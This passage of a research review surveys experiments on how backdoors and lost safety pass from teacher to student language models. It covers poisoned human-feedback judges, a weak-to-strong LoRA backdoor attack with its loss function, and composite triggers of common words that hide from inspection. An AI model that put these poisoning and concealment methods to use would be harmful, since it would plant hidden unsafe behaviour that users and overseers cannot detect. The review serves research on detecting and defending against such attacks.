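Except in the toxicity and email tasks, the supervisor in these experiments supplied labels or single answers. A teacher that writes whole replies gives the student much more to copy. In deliberative alignment, a reasoning model receives a request and a safety policy, works out how the policy applies and then answers. The student trains on the reasoning and the answer but does not see the policy.

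*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) compared seven teachers of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion. A separate safety classifier filtered the teachers' answers before training. Most of the teachers were larger than their students, but the largest student, Qwen 2.5 14B, also learned from three teachers smaller than itself. The table gives this student's rate of harmful answers on two sets of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) and its accuracy on grade-school math problems. Before training on any teacher's text, its rate of harmful answers was 40.0% on the DAN set and 35.4% on WildJailbreak.

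| Teacher | Harmful answers, DAN | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 20.3% | 22.2% | 44.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 18.3% | 17.8% | 68.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 13.0% | 9.8% | 77.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | 13.6% | 15.4% | 84.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 18.3% | 21.0% | 87.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 70 billion | 14.8% | 19.3% | 84.1% |
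| QwQ, 32 billion | 45.1% | 54.2% | 67.8% |

A teacher about a ninth of the student's size halved the student's harmful answers to the DAN prompts. The student's rates of harmful answers were lowest with the 8-billion-parameter teacher. QwQ, which is more than twice the student's size, made the student less safe than it was before training. A teacher's own safety therefore did not reliably predict its student's safety, even though larger teachers had written fewer harmful answers to the training prompts. Li and Cai proved a similar result about accuracy for linear students.

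The smallest teacher damaged the student's math ability the most. This looks like the forgetting of earlier abilities that Moniri and Hassani warn about. A company that checked the student only for harmful answers would have missed the damage to its math.

The harmful answers that remained seem to come largely from the student's earlier behavior. Pathmanathan and Huang analyzed a 0.5-billion-parameter student and found that its token probabilities were closer to those of the original, undistilled model when it gave a harmful answer than when it gave a safe one. They then had each student generate eight answers and chose the one whose internal representation least resembled the original model's. This reduced harmful answers to the DAN prompts by an average of 28%. A student's harmful answers after distillation are therefore not evidence on their own that it learned them from the teacher. Researchers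 also need to test the same student before distillation.

Distillation can also leave a student less safe than both its teacher and its original version. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to make models refuse harmful requests in more languages. Their teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which is of undisclosed size but was safer than any of the students. They used LoRA to train three students on o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. The table shows the students' unsafe-answer rates before and after distillation, and after a second version of the experiment that used only simple refusals.

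| Student | Before | After, all replies | After, simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen appeared again in repeated runs, but the one for Llama was not statistically significant. Three other students of 12 to 14 billion parameters also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points. Full fine-tuning of Gemma led to 19.8% unsafe answers, nearly the same as with LoRA.

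Simple copying cannot explain a jump from 5.0% to 21.6% when the teacher's rate is 3.1%. About a third of o1-mini's replies were what Zhang and colleagues call boundary responses, which are safe but discuss a sensitive subject in some detail. Without these replies, distillation made Llama and Qwen safer than before, and Gemma's increase shrank by more than half. The researchers also suggest that the students amplified small weaknesses in the teacher and forgot some of their earlier safety training, but did not test these explanations separately. A student that judges context less well than its teacher may learn to discuss dangerous subjects without learning the teacher's care.

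That study shows that a student can turn out unsafe even if someone checks its training data for unsafe examples and finds none. However, every student was weaker than its teacher, so the results don't show how a stronger student would react to a weak teacher's boundary responses.

In self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same model. The teacher sees a prompt with some extra text, such as feedback, while the student sees only the prompt and trains to match the teacher's token probabilities. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) repeated this many times, with each updated student becoming the next teacher. The experiment used 20 harmful prompts, all of which the models handled safely at the start. The extra text was harmless, for example a single word of praise.

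When the teacher wrote the training text, compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4, both with 14 billion parameters. When the student wrote the text, as in on-policy distillation, compliance reached 47% to 57% with the same word of praise. Extra text that told the model not to help caused no such increase. These figures come from the worst usable point in training, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest harm scores on a validation set and excluded models that had begun to write nonsense.

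Their tentative explanation is that the extra text slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, which often decide whether it becomes a refusal, and that repetition amplifies the shift. The rise in compliance grew steadily with model size across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model became slightly safer, while compliance in the largest rose by 64 percentage points. Larger models react more strongly to text in their prompts, which gives each round of training a stronger signal. But the teacher and student grew together in this comparison, so it does not show how a large student responds to a small teacher.

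Weak-to-strong training can also take several rounds. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues got better results when a small model taught a medium one, which taught a larger one, and so on, than when the small model taught the largest directly. They measured accuracy along this chain but not safety, so it's unclear whether unsafe drift would build up from one model to the next.

### A poisoned judge

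A supervisor can also train a student by scoring what the student writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of chatbot replies, and developers train a reward model to predict which reply people prefer. They then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Of the tasks Burns and colleagues tested, students improved least on their supervisors in reward modeling, with a typical PGR of about 10%.

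Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who is one of the people comparing replies. The attacker adds a trigger to some harmful prompts and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. To test a reward model, they counted how often it scored the safe reply above the harmful one.

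Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (about 210) reduced the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 75% to 44%. Poisoning 4% reduced it to about 30%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger hardly changed, even with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. Results were similar for the two model sizes.

Getting the backdoor into the chatbot took about ten times as much poison, around 5% of the comparisons. The reward model's accuracy helps explain why. At 44% accuracy, it scores the harmful reply higher in 56% of cases, which is close to chance, so the chatbot gets little consistent training signal toward harmful replies. At 30% accuracy, it scores the harmful reply higher in 70% of cases, and the difference in scores is also larger. More poison also puts more triggered prompts into the chatbot's own training, because both stages use the same prompts. The attacker cannot write the chatbot's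 replies at this stage, so the reward model can only reinforce harmful text that the chatbot happens to produce.

Less than 5% poison was enough when training ran for more epochs or when the attacker targeted a single harmful topic. The 5% figure also depends on the shared prompts. If the developer trained the chatbot on new prompts without the trigger, the reward model would never apply the planted rule.

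For the full process, Rando and Tramèr used reward models of 7 billion parameters to train chatbots of up to 13 billion. This is one of the few experiments where a poisoned supervisor trained a larger model. However, they had first fine-tuned the chatbots on data that included the poison, so the backdoor in the main experiments may come partly from that data. They report that the attack also works when the earlier fine-tuning is clean.

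Some later attacks on preference data do not involve a separate judge. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) poison data for direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves. Because there is no reward model, the attack provides little evidence about what a corrupted supervisor passes on, but it does complicate the measurement of backdoors. The trigger is an angry tone in a violent request, in any wording, and the backdoor carried over to angry phrases absent from training better than backdoors with fixed triggers did. If a tester used other angry phrases as control strings, selectivity would be low even though the backdoor worked as its designer intended.

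### The missing experiment

A brief search of preprints found no direct test of the screening company's situation. Such a test would plant a backdoor in a small labeling model, train a larger model on its labels using the standard weak-to-strong procedure, and compare the larger model's answers with and without the trigger.

The existing experiments address parts of the question of whether backdoors transfer. The fairness results and the errors on long inputs make it plausible that a larger student will copy a mistake tied to a simple feature. Larger students' lower agreement with their supervisors makes it plausible that a student will resist a false label when it already recognizes the right answer. A triggered request combines a simple trigger with recognizably dangerous content, and none of these experiments shows whether a student would copy the teacher's response to it or resist.

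The other gap is that triggers are rare. A trigger may appear in one request out of a hundred or fewer, whereas the census data record sex for every person, and a weak supervisor may get a third of its labels wrong. Results for common errors therefore can't be used to reliably estimate how many triggered examples a larger student would need to learn the backdoor.

The direct test would not require much computing power, because Wen and colleagues' pair of a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student would be large enough for a first attempt. Researchers could vary the trigger exposure from zero upward and repeat the test with students of several sizes. They would also need a second student trained by an otherwise identical supervisor without the backdoor, to separate the effects of the planted rule from those of the supervisor's ordinary mistakes. Zhao and colleagues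 used a small poisoned teacher with a larger student, but their attacker also controls the student's training.

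## Attacks that use a small poisoned model to backdoor a large one

Zhao and colleagues first posted their attack in 2024 as W2SAttack (weak-to-strong attack) and later retitled the revised paper *Breaking PEFT Limitations*. PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is a family of training methods, including LoRA, that use less compute than full fine-tuning. Because full fine-tuning of a large model takes a lot of compute, the attack is meant to work with LoRA, which resists standard poisoning.

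### Why LoRA gets in the attacker's way

The main test uses SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that a model must classify as positive or negative. The attacker wants the model to classify any review with the trigger as negative. In this version, called a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to training reviews that really are negative. Every label stays correct, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack.

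Zhao and colleagues tried four triggers on a 1.3-billion-parameter student from Meta's OPT family. When the trigger was a few rare characters, a standard method known as BadNet, the attack success rate was 99.23% after full fine-tuning and 15.51% after LoRA. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning also lowered the rate for the other triggers, from 99.78% to 78.22% for an inserted sentence, from 99.01% to 81.08% for a particular grammatical structure, and from 99.89% to 37.84% for a particular prompt wording.

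Poisoning more reviews closed only part of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning came close to 100% attack success once more than 250 of the 6,920 training reviews contained the trigger, while LoRA reached only 54.57% with 1,500. Clean labels probably contribute to LoRA's lower rate, because the words of a negative review already predict its label and the student can fit the data without using the trigger.

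Raising LoRA's rank, which sets how many parameters it trains, is a simpler way to strengthen the attack than using a teacher. At rank 8, LoRA trained 0.12% of OPT's parameters. When Zhao and colleagues raised the share to 7.1%, the rare-character attack succeeded 95.16% of the time without a teacher. An attacker who runs the training could do the same, but it would take more memory and produce a larger set of added weights.

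Other groups have also backdoored models with little compute and no teacher. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven attacks that use parameter-efficient fine-tuning. On SST-2, with a Llama 2 chat model of 7 billion parameters, success ranged from 51.5% for BadNet to 100% for two others, one of which optimizes its trigger. The 51.5% probably means that BadNet failed completely, because the benchmark seems to count reviews that were already in the target class, about half of the total. BadNet's 27.4% on a news dataset with four categories is also close to what a clean model would score. So LoRA does seem to block the crudest trigger, but better-designed poison can still work. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) likewise reports that poisoned training data alone can reliably backdoor LoRA adapters, the small files of added weights that people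 share online.

### How the teacher enters the student's training

The attack has two stages. The attacker first fully fine-tunes a small model on poisoned data until its own backdoor works more than 95% of the time. In the main experiments this teacher is BERT, a Google model from 2018 whose two standard versions have 110 million and 340 million parameters. The attacker then trains the large student with LoRA, also on poisoned data, to minimize a loss with three terms:

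α · H(label, student) + β · mean of (F_S − F_T)² + γ · mean of (h_S − h_T)²

The first term is the cross-entropy with the dataset's labels. It keeps the student accurate on ordinary reviews and gives it some evidence of the link between trigger and label. In the second term, F_S and F_T are the student's and teacher's logits for each category. In the third, h_S and h_T are their final hidden states, which represent the review. The coefficients α, β and γ weight the three terms.

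The hidden state has 768 numbers in the smaller BERT, 2,048 in OPT-1.3B and 4,096 in Llama 3 8B, so the subtraction in the third term cannot be done directly. Zhao and colleagues add a linear layer to the teacher that converts its hidden state to the student's length, and they train this layer with the rest of the teacher. The category scores need no conversion because both models sort reviews into the same categories.

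Because the clean-label design puts the trigger only in negative reviews, the student's training data contains no examples of the teacher making the planted mistake. The student trains on triggered reviews that the teacher correctly labels negative, and must extend the link between the trigger and that label to positive reviews by itself.

A likely explanation, which Zhao and colleagues do not test, is that scores hold information that labels lack. Suppose the student's score for "negative" exceeds its score for "positive" by 4 on a triggered review. The student then gives "negative" a probability of 98%, so cross-entropy barely pushes it further (the slope is 0.018). The teacher responds to both the words and the trigger, so its difference might be 8. The squared error (4 − 8)² has a slope of 8, more than 400 times as steep. To close the gap, the student has to learn to respond to the trigger,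 because the review's words don't account for the teacher's larger difference.

### The information-bottleneck argument

Zhao and colleagues offer a different explanation, from information-bottleneck theory. In this theory, a network turns an input X into features Z, which should discard most of X but keep whatever predicts the output Y. Training therefore minimizes

I(X; Z) − λ · I(Z; Y),

where I(A; B) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and λ sets the balance. According to Zhao and colleagues, LoRA changes so few parameters that the student's features fail to connect the trigger with the target label. The poisoned teacher's features do contain that connection, and matching them passes it on. They state the result as an inequality: I(Z; Y) is at least as large for a student trained with their attack as for a student trained with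 LoRA alone.

Plots of the students' features are consistent with the first half of this explanation. Triggered reviews form separate clusters after full fine-tuning, mix with ordinary reviews after LoRA, and separate again after the attack.

The inequality explains little, because it allows the two quantities to be equal and gives no estimate of how much a teacher should help. Like the average errors in the theory of weak-to-strong generalization, it also concerns an average over inputs, which a student's response to a rare trigger hardly affects. For example, when half of the reviews are negative, Y contains one bit of information. A student that is right 95% of the time must already have at least 0.71 bits of that information, with or without a backdoor.

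A shortage of parameters can't be the whole reason that LoRA fails with labels alone. The attack also uses LoRA at rank 8, and the backdoor fits into those parameters once the loss includes the teacher's scores. Labels alone apparently give too weak a signal for the student to learn the backdoor.

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that fits this better, because it concerns how the weights can move during training rather than what the finished model can represent. LoRA first reduces each layer's input to a few weighted sums, eight at rank 8, with random initial weights. Training therefore has fewer directions in which to separate a triggered input from the same input without the trigger. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, but experiments with BERT-large support its main prediction.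 LoRA resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning on most tasks, by as much as 30% on some, and a higher rank weakened the resistance. The poisoned examples in these experiments had false labels, so LoRA's resistance is not limited to clean-label attacks.

LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when Liang and colleagues flipped labels at random. This may partly explain why it gave no significant protection against a weak supervisor's ordinary errors in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Neither theory has been developed for a student that learns from a poisoned teacher's scores.

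### How well the attack works

The students were OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral with 7 billion each, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. Even the smallest is almost four times the size of the larger BERT. Besides SST-2, Zhao and colleagues used CR (customer reviews) and AG News (news stories in four categories). The table shows the average success rate across the four students, first with LoRA alone and then with the poisoned BERT teacher.

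| Trigger | SST-2 | CR | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare characters | 35.9% → 94.4% | 28.8% → 97.3% | 49.5% → 95.5% |
| Inserted sentence | 49.2% → 97.9% | 56.3% → 97.8% | 69.7% → 93.8% |
| Grammatical structure | 80.4% → 91.4% | 85.3% → 91.4% | 78.9% → 98.6% |
| Prompt wording | 65.3% → 98.7% | 56.8% → 97.7% | 56.5% → 98.2% |

With the rare-character trigger on SST-2, accuracy on clean reviews fell from 96.07% to 95.21%. The largest average drop was 3.6 points, with the grammatical-structure trigger on CR.

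Zhao and colleagues report no false trigger rate, but the clean accuracy limits how high it can be. OPT misclassified 6.53% of clean SST-2 reviews after the rare-character attack. If half of the reviews are positive, the student would call at most about 13% of them negative without the trigger, even if every error fell on positive reviews. Its success rate with the trigger was 94.94%, so the gap between the two rates is at least about 82 percentage points. (This assumes that the success rate counts only positive reviews, which is almost certainly true because the 15.51% success rate under LoRA would otherwise have been near 50%.) The student clearly reacts to the trigger, but how selectively it reacts is unknown because the experiments include no similar control strings.

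The attack also worked when the teacher and students were trained on different datasets. Zhao and colleagues poisoned BERT on IMDB film reviews and trained the students on poisoned data from SST-2, another collection of film reviews. The rare-character attack still succeeded 96.5% of the time on average, though clean accuracy was two points lower than with LoRA alone.

GPT-2, whose smallest version has about 120 million parameters, also worked as a teacher for OPT, though less well than BERT. It raised the success rate for rare characters from 54.57% to 89.77%, though the baseline was higher than in the main comparison. The rate rose from 78.22% to 85.70% for the inserted sentence, compared with 99.56% when BERT was the teacher, and from 37.84% to 86.91% for the prompt wording, compared with 95.49% for BERT.

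The poisoned teacher also helped under full fine-tuning when few training examples were poisoned. With 50 triggered examples, the prompt-wording backdoor worked 26.51% of the time when OPT learned from labels alone and 100% of the time when it also learned from the teacher. For the rare-character backdoor, the teacher raised the rate from 74.26% to 96.70%. This may be the paper's most informative result about transfer, because it doesn't involve LoRA and the trigger appears in fewer than 1% of the training reviews.

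Some of the baselines are unstable. For Llama 3 with rare characters on SST-2, the success rate of LoRA alone is 64.58% in one table and 9.46% in another. The two experiments differ in the teacher, but this baseline doesn't use one. The full attack reached 89.99% in the first table and 99.23% in the second, so the teacher added about 25 points in one experiment and 90 in the other.

### Which part of the loss carries the backdoor

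Zhao and colleagues removed the teacher's terms from the loss one at a time, and then together, to find out what each term does. These are the success rates of the rare-character attack on OPT.

| Terms in the loss | SST-2 | CR | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, outputs and hidden states | 94.94% | 98.75% | 94.11% |
| Labels and outputs | 72.28% | 34.10% | 92.11% |
| Labels and hidden states | 14.08% | 27.86% | 70.58% |
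| Labels only | 15.73% | 28.07% | 73.07% |

On all three datasets, matching hidden states but not outputs gave a slightly lower attack success rate than using labels alone. Matching outputs but not hidden states raised the success rate by 57 points on SST-2 and 19 on AG News, but by only 6 on CR, where the attack needed both kinds of matching.

It therefore seems that the output term transfers the backdoor and the hidden states strengthen it. Developers who never look inside their teacher still pass the more important of these two signals to the student if they train it on the teacher's scores, but they pass on neither if they train it on single labels.

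### How far the result reaches

The labels-only row is a no-teacher control, because the student trains on the same kind of poisoned data without BERT. The teacher added about 79 points over this control on SST-2. But the student's training data paired the trigger with the target label in every version of the experiment, so the result shows only that a teacher can strengthen a backdoor already present in the data.

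Isolating the teacher's contribution would require two further controls, including a poisoned teacher with a student that trains only on clean reviews. Under LoRA, the attack's success rate passed 90% only when more than 1,000 training reviews, about 14% of the dataset, contained the trigger. This suggests that the student's own poisoned examples account for much of the attack's success. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* achieved over 80% transfer with clean student data, but from a large teacher to small students and with a trigger optimized for the purpose.

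The other missing control is a clean teacher paired with a student that trains on poisoned reviews. Without it, we can't rule out that distillation makes a student learn any pattern in its data more thoroughly. This seems unlikely, because *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, 2025) later used a clean small teacher to remove backdoors from larger models.

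The screening company's situation is very different. The company runs its own training, chooses its own loss and uses only the small model's labels. Those labels are false on triggered requests, whereas the labels in this attack are correct. Training on false labels directly rewards the student for learning the trigger, so the company may not be safe even though labels alone did not transfer the backdoor under LoRA.

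Classification also makes the attack easier to set up. Two models that sort reviews into the same categories produce comparable scores, but models that write text score tokens, and their scores are harder to compare because a small model's vocabulary often differs from a large one's. The revised paper adds two text-generation tasks, summarizing Chinese radiology reports and solving math word problems. Neither involves a safety-trained model that must refuse a dangerous request, and the paper's main claims are still based on classification.

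No other group appears to have replicated the attack, and *ELBA-Bench* does not include it among the methods it compares. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, describes it as an efficient way to compromise large models, with a success rate near 100%. The report's summary of the attack omits that the student also trains on poisoned examples, so a reader could easily conclude that the teacher alone transfers the backdoor.

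It also seems that no one has extended the method to safety behavior in a student larger than its teacher. Fu and colleagues target safety behavior through a poisoned teacher, but they use on-policy distillation and students no larger than the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different group's similarly named attack, which uses small models to steer a large one as it generates text, without training the large model.

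Anyone who tries such an extension will need a strong baseline that doesn't use a teacher. *ELBA-Bench* reports results for parameter-efficient attacks that used only poisoned data. On a standard set of harmful requests, these attacks succeeded between 15% and 87% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and between 49% and 88% of the time on the 13-billion-parameter version.

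## Distillation from a backdoored teacher on clean data

In Zhao and colleagues' attack, the attacker puts triggered examples into the student's training data. The screening company would collect its own data and run its own training, so only the teacher would come from outside the company. Researchers have studied this situation in chat models and classifiers, but only with students about the same size as their teachers or smaller.

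### Six backdoors that did not survive

De Muri and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used six existing backdoored Llama 2 teachers, each with a trigger that makes it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They distilled each teacher into an untampered Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, using logit distillation on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions. They gave every model 300 harmful requests and had another language model judge the answers. The table shows the rates of harmful answers with and without the trigger.

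| Trigger | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 2.7% → 23.3% | 3.0% → 0.7% |
| Any one of several strings | 5.0% → 10.3% | 4.3% → 4.3% |
| Several strings together | 5.3% → 36.7% | 4.3% → 3.7% |
| A phrase about the date | 4.7% → 21.0% | 3.7% → 5.7% |
| A topic | 3.3% → 19.3% | 2.0% → 5.0% |
| Rando and Tramèr's poisoned feedback | 12.7% → 93.3% | 1.3% → 2.0% |

No student's rate exceeded 5.7%. The trigger did not raise the rate in three of the students, and it added at most 3 percentage points in the others.

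Five of these six results are weak evidence because the backdoors worked poorly even in the teachers. If a teacher gives harmful answers only 5 points more often with the trigger, a student could copy it perfectly and still show almost no effect. Rando and Tramèr's model is the best test because its trigger works well in the teacher, adding 81 points there but less than one point in the student.

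De Muri and colleagues attribute the failures to the rarity of the triggers. Attackers usually choose rare words so that nobody activates the backdoor by accident, and the words in these triggers appear in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or in none. As in the linear models of the theory section, nothing in training pushes a student to change its response to a feature that its inputs never activate. Even when a trigger word does appear in Alpaca, it is usually in a harmless request. The teacher answers such requests with or without its backdoor, so the student can learn little from the reply about how the teacher would respond to a harmful one.

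### A trigger made of common words

An attacker who can guess the user's data can avoid this problem. Many users distill on the same few public datasets, so De Muri and colleagues built triggers from three words that are each common in such a dataset but rarely occur together. The words of their trigger for the Alpaca dataset appear in 4,585, 5,425 and 3,792 of its 52,000 instructions, but all three appear together in only 128. The teacher therefore shows almost no sign of its backdoor while it generates the training data.

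The backdoor reaches the student through the individual trigger words. When the researchers poisoned the teacher, they removed every ordinary training example that contained any of the three. In the remaining data, the words appeared only alongside the planted behavior, so no example trained the teacher to ignore one that appeared alone. As a result, a single trigger word can shift the teacher's probabilities slightly toward the planted behavior.

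Suppose, with invented numbers, that a backdoor with three trigger words makes the teacher answer in French. On an ordinary English prompt the odds of a French answer are 1 to 10,000, and each trigger word multiplies them by 30. One word raises the probability of French to 0.3%, two raise it to 8%, and all three raise it to 73%. When a prompt contains one trigger word, about 997 of 1,000 sampled answers are still in English, so someone reading them would see little sign of the backdoor. But in logit distillation, the student trains on the rise from 0.01% to 0.3% every time one of the words occurs, and it can learn the factor of 30 for each word separately. The three factors multiply to give the whole backdoor, even if the student never trained on a prompt with all three words.

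The experiments mostly support this account. De Muri and colleagues also made triggers for ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and for CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks. Both backdoors transferred even though no prompt in either dataset contains all three words of its trigger. They also removed every Alpaca instruction that contained any of the trigger words, then put these instructions back in stages. Transfer grew stronger as they put more back. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the words, probably because these are by far the most numerous.

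In the experiments with harmful requests, one-word triggers transferred poorly. That result fits this account less well, because the account implies that a single common word should transfer at least as well as a combination.

If students do learn the words separately, they may also respond to prompts that contain only two of the three. The false trigger rate does not measure this, because the researchers calculate it on prompts without adding any of the words. Prompts with one or two of the words would be the right controls for measuring selectivity.

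### Where the 60% figure comes from

The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 student. When the trigger words came only from Alpaca, the teacher gave harmful answers 99.0% of the time with the trigger and 3.1% without it. The researchers then let the attacker anticipate more datasets and take three candidate words from each. The table shows how often the student gave harmful answers without and with the trigger.

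| Source of the trigger words | Distilled on Alpaca | Distilled on ShareGPT | Distilled on CodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.9% → 23.9% | 2.2% → 7.8% | 2.3% → 8.9% |
| Alpaca and ShareGPT | 2.2% → 13.8% | 4.2% → 37.7% | 3.2% → 11.8% |
| Alpaca, ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca | 2.6% → 16.9% | 6.4% → 59.9% | 9.0% → 36.9% |

The student with the highest rate, 59.9%, has a conditional gap of 53.5 points, so it clearly has a backdoor. But the rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers test each student by inserting all the candidate words into the request, three in the top row and up to nine in the bottom one. Some of the increase may come from the larger number of words. Anticipating more datasets can also make the attack less successful. On Alpaca, the success rate fell from 23.9% to 16.9%, and adding a fourth dataset of mathematics problems lowered the ShareGPT result to 47.2%.

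Without the trigger, these students were often safer than students of an untampered teacher, which gave harmful answers about 10% of the time on the same three datasets. The poisoned teacher's training included many refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and the students seem to have learned to refuse such requests too. A user choosing between the two students by an ordinary safety test would probably pick the backdoored one.

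The attack's success rate also depends heavily on the student's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With the Alpaca trigger and Alpaca data, De Muri and colleagues measured a success rate of 23.9% at their usual learning rate and 59.6% at one 2.5 times as high. The higher rate lowered the student's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 60% to 51%, a drop that a user might notice. But with LoRA at a high learning rate, the attack success rate was 48.2% and MMLU accuracy was 58%.

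LoRA therefore gave little protection here. At the lower learning rate, about as much of the backdoor transferred with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, LoRA blocked a crude trigger when the student trained on labels alone, but the attack succeeded once the student also matched the teacher's scores, as students do from the start in logit distillation.

### A backdoor or a loss of safety

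De Muri and colleagues repeated the experiment with other pairs of models, using Alpaca both to choose the trigger and to distill. They also planted a harmless behavior, a switch to French, and tested it on 500 real user prompts. The table gives the students' rates without and with the trigger.

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers | Answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion → Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 45.3% → 63.3% | 1.7% → 49.7% |
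| Llama 2, 7 billion → Llama 2, 7 billion | 5.1% → 25.3% | 1.9% → 62.8% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion → Mistral, 7 billion | 21.1% → 20.7% | 3.3% → 68.6% |

The backdoor on harmful requests is about as strong in the Qwen student as in the Llama 2 student, with conditional gaps of 18 and 20 points. The Qwen student's attack success rate is more than twice as high, but most of its harmful answers need no trigger. The Mistral student has no measurable backdoor on harmful requests, only the general loss of safety described in the first section.

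Ordinary distillation could have caused that loss, but the comparison includes no students of clean teachers for these pairs to test this. The poisoned teachers are not the obvious cause, since they gave harmful answers only about 4% of the time without the trigger. Training settings may also matter. At the lowest learning rate De Muri and colleagues tried with the Llama 3 pair, the student gave harmful answers 31.6% of the time without the trigger and 39.9% with it. A higher learning rate produced a much clearer backdoor with the same teacher and data.

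The switch to French transferred far more cleanly, with gaps of 48 to 65 points and hardly any false triggering. It transferred best from Llama 2 to Mistral, the pair in which the backdoor on harmful requests disappeared. The trigger's effect can therefore pass between models from different developers, which rules out one explanation for the Mistral result.

The more likely explanation is that the training data exposes the two behaviors differently. Any prompt can have a French answer, so Alpaca's harmless instructions show directly how a trigger word changes the odds of French. To acquire the backdoor for unsafe behavior, the student must extend what it learns from harmless instructions to harmful requests, which Alpaca rarely contains. A student that loses some of its safety training also gives harmful answers, whereas ordinary distillation on English data doesn't tend to produce French.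 Answering in French is therefore a good test of whether a trigger transfers, but it probably overstates how well an attacker could transfer unsafe behavior.

### The teacher's text compared with its probabilities

The composite trigger depends on small shifts in probability that rarely change what the teacher writes, so a student that trains only on the teacher's text should miss most of these shifts. Mansurov and colleagues tested this with teachers that refuse ordinary requests when a trigger is present. They used a Qwen3 teacher of 1.7 billion parameters to train students of 1.7 and 0.6 billion, and a Gemma teacher labeled 4B to train students labeled 4B and 2B. All students trained on the same 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, so only the training signal differed.

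Three of the four triggers were a single rare word or number. The fourth imitated De Muri and colleagues' design and used three words that are common in the distillation data. These are the four students' average refusal rates when the trigger was present, and the conditional gap after logit distillation.

| Trigger | Before distillation | Text distillation | Logit distillation | Gap after logit distillation |
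|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1.8% | 1.3% | 21.5% | 17.9 points |
| One number | 3.5% | 1.4% | 22.0% | 18.9 points |
| Another number | 2.8% | 1.5% | 23.1% | 19.9 points |
| Three common words | 0.8% | 1.1% | 57.5% | 52.6 points |

Text distillation passed on almost none of the refusals with any trigger. Logit distillation passed on a large share, especially with the composite trigger. Rates for that trigger ranged from 19.0% to 85.5% and were higher in students as large as their teacher. The 57.5% average is for the most successful trigger only, and the average over all four triggers is 31.0%. Most of these results come from a single training run, so the exact figures could change if the experiments were repeated.

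The three rare triggers transferred, which is surprising because De Muri and colleagues' rare triggers did not. One reason may be that these teachers had much stronger backdoors, refusing at least 98.5% of triggered requests. Or the students may have learned to refuse odd-looking requests in general. When the trigger was the rare word or a number, the larger Qwen student blamed the inserted string in a fifth to a third of its refusals, treating it as a typing error or an invalid term. With the composite trigger, whose words make a request ungrammatical, students often replied that they did not understand the question. The original models answered the same requests, so the students did pick up some refusal behavior from their teachers. But Mansurov and colleagues did not test similar control strings to check whether the refusals were specific to the triggers, and Sumit and colleagues' teachers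 show how easily a model can learn to refuse any meaningless string.

The students also rarely repeated the refusal sentence that the researchers had planted. Searching for that exact sentence gave a success rate of 0% for every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests. A user who relied on this search would have concluded that no backdoor had transferred.

### Why a broad change passes more easily

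In a parallel experiment, Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on exam questions. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the training data included the test questions. For ARC-Challenge, a school science exam, the teacher trained on questions separate from the test. No student saw questions from either exam.

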